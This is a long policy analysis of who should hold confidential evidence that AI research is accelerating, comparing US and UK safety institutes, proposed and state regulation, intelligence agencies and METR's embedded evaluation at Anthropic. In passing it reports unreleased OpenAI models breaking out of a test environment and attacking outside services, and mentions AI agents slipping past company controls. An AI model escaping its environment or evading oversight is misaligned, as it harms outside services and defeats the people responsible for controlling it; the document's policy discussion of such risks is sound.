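CAISI's leadership was unstable in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. CyberScoop reported that his replacement, Fall, left after three months, just as the White House was giving the centre a larger role in deciding which models represented a big advance. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited public reports that the White House had ousted both men, but the Associated Press reported that Fall resigned.

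In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a story by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

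Critics told the news agency that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. A White House official had earlier given the best defence of the change, telling The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

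That is close to what IFP asked for. The Mythos episode showed the harm of leaving the experts out, and moving them into the building where officials make decisions would fix that. But IFP wanted the centre to have autonomy as well as access, and wanted the Commerce Department to remain the government's lead on advanced AI. Scientists who report directly to a president can tell the president something unwelcome, but the president's staff can also tell them what to work on and what to leave out.

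The informality is probably the most worrying part. If a White House aide asked to see a company's compute breakdown held by CAISSI, there might be no rules on access and no record of the request, as there would be in a formal system, and the company might never find out. A White House committed to American leadership in AI could also have a motive to play down evidence of a dangerous acceleration, or to favour one company over another. No public report shows that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding or misused a developer's data, but it is hard to see how outsiders would know while the centre isn't publishing.

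Other decisions have made the arrangements harder to follow. Less than a week after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not released it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify, by September 1, the departures, the deletion and the block on reports. Congress's ability to ask such questions is part of the accountability that supporters value. But Transformer notes that the centre's duty to advise federal agencies on AI risks is not set in law, so an administration can change much of the centre's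 work without asking Congress.

### Washington asks to go first

UK AISI has more money and has kept publishing, but the companies it most needs to watch are American. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of approved organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

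Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the US wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions for *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

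It was unclear how firm the policy was. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before the Mythos 5.1 story broke, and had received a preview of the original Mythos in April. Perhaps the Americans had gone first on those occasions. The administration then dropped the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried via Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on that either.

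The official's reason makes sense for a model that can find flaws in computer networks, since the owners of those networks need time to fix them. It doesn't apply to acceleration evidence, because a table of research spending doesn't help anyone break into a network. But the administration might treat a detailed account of how American companies use their compute as a strategic secret, and an ally's institute might then have to wait a long time for it. UK AISI would need the White House's goodwill as well as the company's, and it lost the White House's for several weeks over a model it had expected to test.

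The dispute also weakens the hope that the institutes could check each other. They have worked together on Chinese models. Khanna's letter quotes their joint preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. If both institutes received the same acceleration evidence from American companies, it would be much harder for either government to suppress a warning. Under a US-first rule, the other institute would receive the evidence only after the US government allowed it.

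### Asking for unwelcome data

Companies have cooperated with the institutes for more than two years without any legal duty to do so, but this may not be a good guide to how they would treat acceleration evidence. When a company submits a model for testing, government experts look for vulnerabilities that its own staff missed, and the company can tell customers that they did. It gets no comparable service for handing over its compute breakdown. Doing so may lead to awkward questions, and if the data show research speeding up sharply, it gives the government a reason to intervene. If an institute depends on goodwill, companies are therefore most likely to refuse its requests when the data matter most, unless they are themselves frightened by what they see.

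Institute staff may also hesitate to ask for evidence. If a company can respond by ending access to its models, an official who requests a spreadsheet puts the whole testing programme at risk. IFP's plan to station staff with developers would make asking harder because the company could send them home, but it would also help because the company would then have to explain why.

That need to explain is an institute's main source of pressure. UK AISI couldn't demand access to Mythos 5.1, but its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. Several news organisations covered the story, and the White House changed its position within six weeks, though the reports don't establish that the publicity caused the change. An institute could use publicity more deliberately by publishing a yearly list of the kinds of data it requested from each company and whether it received them, without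 revealing any figures. UK AISI could start now if ministers agreed, whereas CAISSI would first need permission to publish again.

Companies might also cooperate more readily with a federal institute when they fear stricter regulation. When OpenAI signed its memorandum in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". OpenAI opposed a safety bill with penalties that California was considering at the time. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the federal institute, so the threat of a state law can't have been their only motive. But under the 2024 agreements they were providing models to test, so their continued cooperation doesn't show whether they would share research data without that threat.

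## The case for a regulator with legal powers

A company can decline to answer a government institute's questions, but it may be breaking the law if it refuses to answer a regulator's. Supporters of a regulator argue that the power to compel answers matters most for evidence that would hurt the company supplying it, because no company will keep volunteering such evidence.

### Demanding, checking and punishing

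Suppose a developer finds that AI agents now choose most of its experiments and that its staff approve the choices within seconds. Telling the government might bring restrictions, which the company would face alone if rivals kept quiet about similar findings. A regulator with the legal power to demand the data can prevent every developer from staying silent. A company could still send a misleading answer, so the regulator also needs the power to inspect the underlying records and punish false answers.

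In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform, because the evidence that would show whether research automation leads to runaway progress or stalls "sits in internal deployments that developers are incentivized to keep private." ARI also wants the disclosure system in place soon, because people oversee less of the research as automation grows.

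The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, combines all three powers. The largest developers would have to hire an outside verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the report first. The verifier would have to certify that it had left out nothing material, and Commerce could order another assessment to check the verifier's findings. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations.

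Under the bill, a developer could still redact the public copy, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, but the government would have the full version. If officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask Commerce to review it.

Even judged by its own aims, the bill has weaknesses. Its ban on knowingly false statements covers developers' public reports on new models but not the confidential summaries they would send to Commerce every quarter, so prosecutors would have to rely on the general federal law against lying to the government. The summaries would also cover only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. A small, efficient model could do much of a company's research without appearing in the summaries. As algorithms improve, more models will fit under the threshold, yet the bill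 lets Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. ARI starts from the same number but would have the regulator adjust it and eventually define covered models by what they can do.

### Who would see the files

California and New York have passed laws under which the state receives some confidential reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act gives enforcement powers to the European Commission, whose AI Office also receives reports under a voluntary Code of Practice. The table compares their terms with those of the FRONTIER Act. "Internal-use summaries" are summaries of a developer's own assessments of the catastrophic risks from using its models in-house.

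| Holder | What it receives | Who else may see it | Protection from public-records requests | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services (SB 53) | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports may go to the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government; only staff who need to know may see the summaries | The law exempts both by name | Developers' redacted safety documents; the legislature gets yearly anonymised incident totals from 2027 |
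| New York Department of Financial Services (RAISE Act) | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The attorney general, who enforces the law | At least trade secrets and business information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury | Developers' redacted safety documents and a yearly report from the state |
| EU AI Office (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Safety frameworks and model reports, unredacted unless national security law prevents it; other data on request | National authorities and appointed experts; foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement | EU law protects commercial interests and investigations unless a public interest overrides them | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, without sensitive details |
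| US Commerce Department (proposed FRONTIER Act) | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and verifiers' full reports | The US attorney general may see verifiers' full reports on request; state attorneys general may opt in to receive reports | The bill exempts verifiers' reports but has no specific exemption for the summaries | Redacted verifiers' reports; Congress and the president get yearly anonymised incident totals |

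None of these bodies would automatically receive much acceleration evidence. A company summarizing why a model is safe to use in-house might mention how much research the model does, but it wouldn't have to disclose how it divides its compute. The confidentiality terms still matter, because a legislature that wanted a regulator to collect such figures would probably add that requirement to one of these systems.

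California gives companies the clearest promise of confidentiality, since nobody has to argue about whether a particular summary is a trade secret. It also holds less of their material. When a developer redacts a public document, SB 53 requires the developer to keep the original for five years, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send it to Commerce. An office that never receives the redacted passages can't leak them, but it also can't judge whether the company had good reason to remove them.

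New York's general records law protects an agency's own conclusions more clearly than the federal law does. Its exemption covers information derived from what a company supplied, so an official estimate of how much a developer's research had sped up could be exempt if releasing it would do enough competitive harm.

The EU's confidentiality article, Article 78, limits what officials may collect as well as what they may reveal. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it, which leaves less for spies to steal. But the deletion rule could make acceleration harder to measure, because tracking a trend requires old figures, and the AI Office would have to show that it still needed last year's. The Code's national security exception also gives the US government some influence over what the EU sees. If the US restricted the export of detailed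 compute figures, an American company could lawfully leave them out of its report.

Confidential reports could have the most readers under the FRONTIER Act. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, and the bill permits but does not require Commerce to write rules for sending them securely. The bill's exemption applies only to the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a copy in a state attorney general's office might come under that state's records law, and a journalist could request it from whichever state had the weakest protection. The missing exemption for quarterly summaries looks like an oversight that Congress could easily correct. Limiting the number of copies would be harder, because the states would want something in return for the bill's restrictions on their own AI laws.

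NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to an earlier draft of the bill on similar grounds. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the auditing and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that doing without outside verifiers would be riskier.

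It is also unclear who at Commerce would read the reports. The bill's text largely supports the complaint in the title of a forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The new under secretary for AI security first appears in a list of definitions, and developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them. Commerce would need specialists to understand the data it could legally demand, and Congress would have to find the money for them elsewhere. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

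### Reporting on automation every quarter

The Commerce Department had tried to collect related data before. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on their training of very large models and their largest computing clusters. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets companies request confidential treatment. Officials who wilfully breach that confidentiality face up to a year in prison, though the president may override the protection in the interest of national defence. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the bureau never finalised the rule.

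The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, commented on the proposal in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. IAPS warned that quarterly reports might miss a rapid breakthrough and asked for extra reports when one occurred. It also suggested that the bureau could act as a clearing house, tagging groups of reports for particular recipients for a limited time. An official studying chip demand, for example, might see compute figures for three months but no incident reports. None of the four systems in the table has such precise controls written into its law.

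ARI's blueprint deals with breakthroughs by copying the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly reports and promptly file an extra one when something important happens. A developer would report on AI research automation every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. Suppose AI agents working on their own used 20% of a developer's research compute in March and 50% in May. If the regulator's rules counted that increase as material, the regulator would learn of it in May instead of waiting for the summer filing.

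The filings would be based on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output a person had examined. Companies could add their own estimates of how many researchers' hours AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. This priority is sensible because METR could learn little from Anthropic's staff survey.

ARI proposes keeping the filings confidential and exempting them from freedom of information requests. The government would publish a yearly report on the industry as a whole, and developers would publish summaries of only the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI considers this category less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. It may be right about the commercial risk, but Chan and colleagues rated several measures of oversight as moderately to highly sensitive because they could expose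 weak points. If a summary revealed that people checked only 2% of the code that AI agents wrote, an intruder would know that malicious code had a good chance of getting through.

In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on ARI's framework in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs the reporting system that ARI's framework copies.

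*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an IAPS paper by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a narrower kind of secrecy. It offers companies a single standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code. The reports would contain indicators of two kinds of threat, one of them from insiders, such as an employee who might misuse a model. Maheshwari and colleagues intend the insider indicators mainly for regulators and would leave them out of the public summary. They also suggest that companies can generally limit the reports to their most capable or riskiest internal model, which would keep the confidential file small. Timing also matters, since Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

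ARI's rule mostly protects commercial secrets, while the IAPS rule protects details that could help someone inside a company do harm. A figure for how a company divides its compute would be confidential under ARI's rule but not clearly protected under the IAPS rule. A regulator collecting evidence of acceleration would probably need both rules, and should be able to tell a company which one it was applying.

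### When the reader can also prosecute

The main objection to giving this evidence to a regulator is that companies tell as little as possible to anyone who can take them to court. OpenAI and Anthropic were reminded of that risk in October 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from them about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the investigation. The government uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit.

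On October 26 the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) noted in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic was pitching its planned share sale to investors that day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI responded publicly that it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

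Companies had reported some of their incidents themselves. In July unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, and IFP notes that Anthropic later reported similar but less serious incidents. A company deciding how much to write about its next incident now has to consider how the account would read in court. Its lawyers could legally make the account much less useful by defining terms narrowly and answering only the exact question. They might also advise against surveying staff on how often AI makes the important decisions, since prosecutors could demand the results. That advice would be especially harmful to evidence of acceleration, because much of it exists only if a company chooses to collect it.

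No public evidence so far suggests that the FTC's demands have made either company say less, and both have since published their records of pretraining loss. Those records are weak evidence against the objection, because a loss curve would be of little use in a consumer protection case. Incident reports and permission lists would be a better test, but outsiders can't see what a company decided not to record.

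Supporters of regulation reply that one body can collect the evidence while another brings the cases. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. ARI would let Congress either combine the functions or divide them among agencies, and would promise developers no penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone." A developer's engineers could then answer technical questions without treating the person asking as a legal opponent.

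Some plans let the same body receive confidential reports and enforce the rules. In the EU, the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. A US Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The FRONTIER Act divides the roles between Commerce and the Justice Department, but the US attorney general could ask for a verifier's full report, and a state attorney general who opted in could both read the confidential reports and sue over violations.

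Even a complete separation would address only the fear of prosecution. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A developer in a close race might fear a suspension far more than a fine. ARI's promise wouldn't remove this fear, since ARI's plan also includes emergency powers to halt development. The promise shouldn't remove it, because the government wants the evidence partly so that it can intervene.

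Separation also doesn't protect the copies that stay with the company, because the FTC can demand those directly, whoever else has received them. Curi's source said the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations as well. If these include independent evaluators, giving evidence to a nonprofit wouldn't protect it from FTC demands either.

A better protection would be to bar prosecutors from using a confidential report against the company that filed it, except to prove that the report was false. They could still build a case from other evidence, so a company couldn't escape punishment for an offence by reporting it first. The law would also have to specify what companies must measure and how long they must keep the records, as ARI proposes, because otherwise a nervous company would be safest if it stopped measuring.

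## The case for intelligence and defence agencies

A regulator could force a developer to hand over its evidence and then struggle to protect it. Intelligence and defence agencies already have security-cleared staff, computer networks separate from the internet, and decades of practice at catching spies. A civilian office would need years to acquire all of these, and AI research may have sped up a good deal by then.

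### Seeing both sides of a race

Intelligence agencies can also compare American evidence with what they know about foreign programmes. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. Suppose an American developer's records show that AI has doubled the speed of its research. If Chinese developers continue at the old pace, within a year they will be about 20 months behind, and the United States would have time to be cautious. If they have doubled their speed too, they could cover the original eight-month gap in four months. The American records look the same in both cases, so a president deciding whether to slow research down would also need to know whether Chinese research has sped up.

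IFP wants the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to work with the CIA and FBI on a joint operation against Chinese AI companies and their regulators. It also wants intelligence agencies to track where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute, as they already track nuclear material. Evidence from American companies could help with this tracking. An analyst who had seen how one company's use of its data centres changed as AI took over its experiments would know better what to look for in infrared images of another company's data centres.

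Agencies that help developers keep out foreign spies would probably see some acceleration evidence anyway, because it is hard to guard a company's research secrets without knowing roughly what they are. A law of December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. IFP would go further and have the agencies help companies mislead industrial spies, some of which may be AI agents.

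Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that "no startup can handle superintelligence." Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI work and run it from secure facilities, in which case the evidence would be classified from the start. Others want the agencies involved but not in charge. Budd, the Republican senator, called the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources" critical, but asked that CAISI work alongside it and keep publishing. IFP wants the Commerce Department to keep the lead and the NSA to tell CAISI how much AI has improved the NSA's codebreaking.

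### What the 2026 order set up

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave these agencies a formal role in testing commercial AI. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

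Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", which developers and officials choose together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order gives a consulting role to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, but ONCD has been more involved in practice. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May that ONCD was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing, and companies later sent ONCD confidential customer lists for choosing partners.

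Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called putting an intelligence agency in the lead "a significant institutional choice" and warned that a voluntary scheme could become an expectation. Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce directive led to the suspension of public access worldwide within ninety minutes, under an authority the government had never used this way. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Developers deciding whether to volunteer that summer therefore knew that the government could restrict their models if they displeased it.

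The order doesn't call for evidence of acceleration. Its benchmark measures hacking, and the 30 days come just before release, which is also a drawback of the institutes' tests. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has a more relevant job. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 2026. It must forecast the path to artificial general intelligence, assess how adversaries are pursuing it, and report by January 31, 2027. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June nothing public showed that it had met.

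### Thirty records, none released

The order makes the hacking benchmark secret but doesn't require secrecy for the voluntary framework. When officials finished the framework in August, one told reporters that its being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed selected companies instead. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that other companies might not join because they knew too little about the framework.

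Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued ONCD and three other agencies on September 1. It said it wanted only the unclassified rules, and it did not request the benchmarks or thresholds. Two weeks later, the White House science office sent the group 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they contained almost nothing except redactions and the names of two officials who had taken part.

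The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On October 30, ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies, saying it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index. "GOLD EAGLE", also created under the order, is a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws.

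| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the index lists | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the framework | A seven-page document dated July 31 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; legal and presidential privilege |
| Terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE | Nothing | None given |
| Documents naming the trusted partners | 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |
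| The legal authority for both programmes | A seven-page draft of an executive order | Legal and presidential privilege |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified material. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless part of the framework was always classified or someone classified it later. In the documents it had reviewed by November 6, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims. The government's refusal to name partners does show that it is protecting information companies gave it, which might reassure a developer.

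Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). In the same article, Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." That distinction would suit acceleration evidence. An agency could keep a developer's figures secret and still publish who may see them, for what purpose and for how long. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators made a similar request in August, asking for an unclassified explanation of the framework, with a classified annex if necessary.

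### Setting the test and marking it

Even people with clearances may have trouble correcting a mistake under the current arrangements. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a memo objecting that the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. A developer loses time and money if the agency wrongly puts its model above the threshold, and a dangerous model is released without safeguards if the agency wrongly leaves it below. Developers can't see the benchmarks, so they can't check whether the NSA treats them equally, and they may decide that volunteering isn't worth the trouble.

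The memo proposes assigning the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified work for the Pentagon. A developer would give one of these centres direct access to its model. The centre would test the model in isolation, keep full logs, and report that the model was above the threshold, that it was below it, or that the centre could not tell. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but another organisation's test results would be on file. The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

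This kind of second reader is more important for acceleration evidence than for hacking scores, because so much of it is open to interpretation. The centres' independence is limited, though. They are paid by the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, rather than by developers, and they must disclose all their activities to their sponsor. They would be well placed to catch an honest error, but less able to resist a sponsor who wanted a particular answer.

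### Spies among the inspectors

The United Nations tried combining inspection with intelligence in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies and borrowed many of its experts from governments. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and told inspectors where to look. In June 1991 this help led a team to a convoy of trucks carrying undeclared equipment for enriching uranium, which the inspectors photographed while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

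UNSCOM later began listening to Iraqi radio traffic, with help from several governments, to learn how officials were hiding things from it. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence was also running an operation UNSCOM didn't know about. Some of the American technicians who built relay stations for UNSCOM's remote cameras at Iraqi sites were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to the Post, the results were valuable to American military planners but were mostly unrelated to banned weapons.

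It's hard to say how much this harmed the inspections, because Iraq had obstructed them for years and stopped cooperating altogether in October 1998, before the press reported the spying. The inspectors left that December, just ahead of American and British air strikes. The first reports, in January, supported what Iraq had been saying about the inspectors and made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The Security Council replaced it with a new commission that employed its own inspectors. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to the commission. Iraq didn't admit weapons inspectors again until November 2002, after nearly four years without them. Four months later the United States invaded, largely over stockpiles that turned out not to exist. Inspections in the intervening years might have shown this sooner.

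An American developer's position is very different from Iraq's. The developer would know that the NSA was reading its data, and could go to court, complain to Congress or leave a voluntary scheme. Iraq was hiding weapons from a hostile power, and spying was one of the few ways to find them. American law sharply restricts spying on American companies, so at home the agencies, like any other holder, would have to rely on what developers chose or were compelled to hand over. Their special skill in finding hidden things would be useful mostly abroad.

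The comparison is much closer for an international inspectorate that visited both American and Chinese developers. Each country would have good reason to suspect inspectors on loan from the other's government. Developers might also worry that their own country's agencies would use evidence for something other than its stated purpose. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a list of ways in which AI agents had slipped past a company's controls would interest the staff who do either job. CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), by the NSA's first chief risk officer, recalls the "painful chasm" that opened between the government and the technology industry after Edward Snowden revealed the agency's surveillance practices.

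### What the agencies might do with it

Classification would exclude most of the people who could spot a mistake. Nobody without a clearance could challenge a classified estimate the way a forum commenter challenged METR's reading of OpenAI's loss record. Even the company that supplied the data might not see the estimate, because the order provides for sharing the government's assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

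Allies would also find it harder to learn what the United States knew. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. This objection is weaker for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets with the NSA for generations. They might get evidence of acceleration more reliably through those agencies than through UK AISI, which depends on companies' goodwill. The European Union, which has its own AI regulator, has no comparable arrangement.

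A more serious problem is that defence agencies want to use the models themselves. A presidential memorandum of June 5 tells them to make the most advanced ones widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in a memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. Without leaking or falsifying anything, an official who agreed might see evidence of a runaway as good news and keep it quiet while the Pentagon bought more of that company's models. Private knowledge of which developer was pulling ahead would also help the government decide which companies to court or pressure.

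Supporters can argue that some evidence is too dangerous to keep outside these agencies. If a developer found a way for AI to run its own research on a tenth of the usual compute, every large intelligence service would want the details, and a university or small nonprofit couldn't keep their spies out for long. This argument is persuasive for such methods and for security weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed, but much less so for staff surveys or a yearly compute total. The original would also stay on the developer's own network, and a copy in a classified vault doesn't help much if a spy can steal the same file from the company. The danger is therefore a better argument for helping developers with security than for giving the agencies custody.

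Under a rule like Blix's, a civilian holder could use the agencies' intelligence without giving them all its evidence. The agencies would send the holder their estimates of foreign progress, and its cleared staff would compare these with the American evidence. Company data would not go to the agencies by default. IFP's plan, in which Commerce leads and the NSA supplies information, comes close to this. The agencies might be reluctant to share their best sources with civilians. The rule would also need to be in law, because a president could otherwise simply order the holder to send company data to the agencies.

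## The case for independent evaluators working inside the company

An agency that collects a developer's evidence has to keep a copy, and a spy, a court or the agency's own government could get hold of it. METR, Anthropic and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argue for embedded evaluators instead. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They study the data, question the staff who produced it and publish their conclusions, while the raw data stays with the company.

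### Why go to the data

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for letting outsiders in. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions about risk, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. It hopes that deep access will close the gap between what evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems.

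Working inside the company also makes the evidence easier to interpret. If the compute used by a developer's AI agents doubles in a month, the agents may have taken over more of the experiments, or someone may have left a badly written job running. An evaluator on site can ask the engineer the same day, whereas an official reading a quarterly filing may never learn that the increase needed explaining.

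The arrangement also limits what other people can obtain. If the Federal Trade Commission sends demands to outside evaluators, an evaluator who left the data behind can offer only notes and memories. But the company still controls the evidence after the evaluator leaves. When Tadepalli argued that METR had given AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, the figures that could settle the argument belonged to Anthropic, and METR couldn't publish them without the company's consent.

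### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR ran the most thorough public test of the idea so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

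*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the data as including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR worked from records and conversations. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Launch dates don't show this, and models the company decides not to sell have no launch date. A list of internal dates may be more useful for measuring acceleration than another month of testing.

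### About twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two rates of growth:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's central estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A speed-up of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year, as if scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since.

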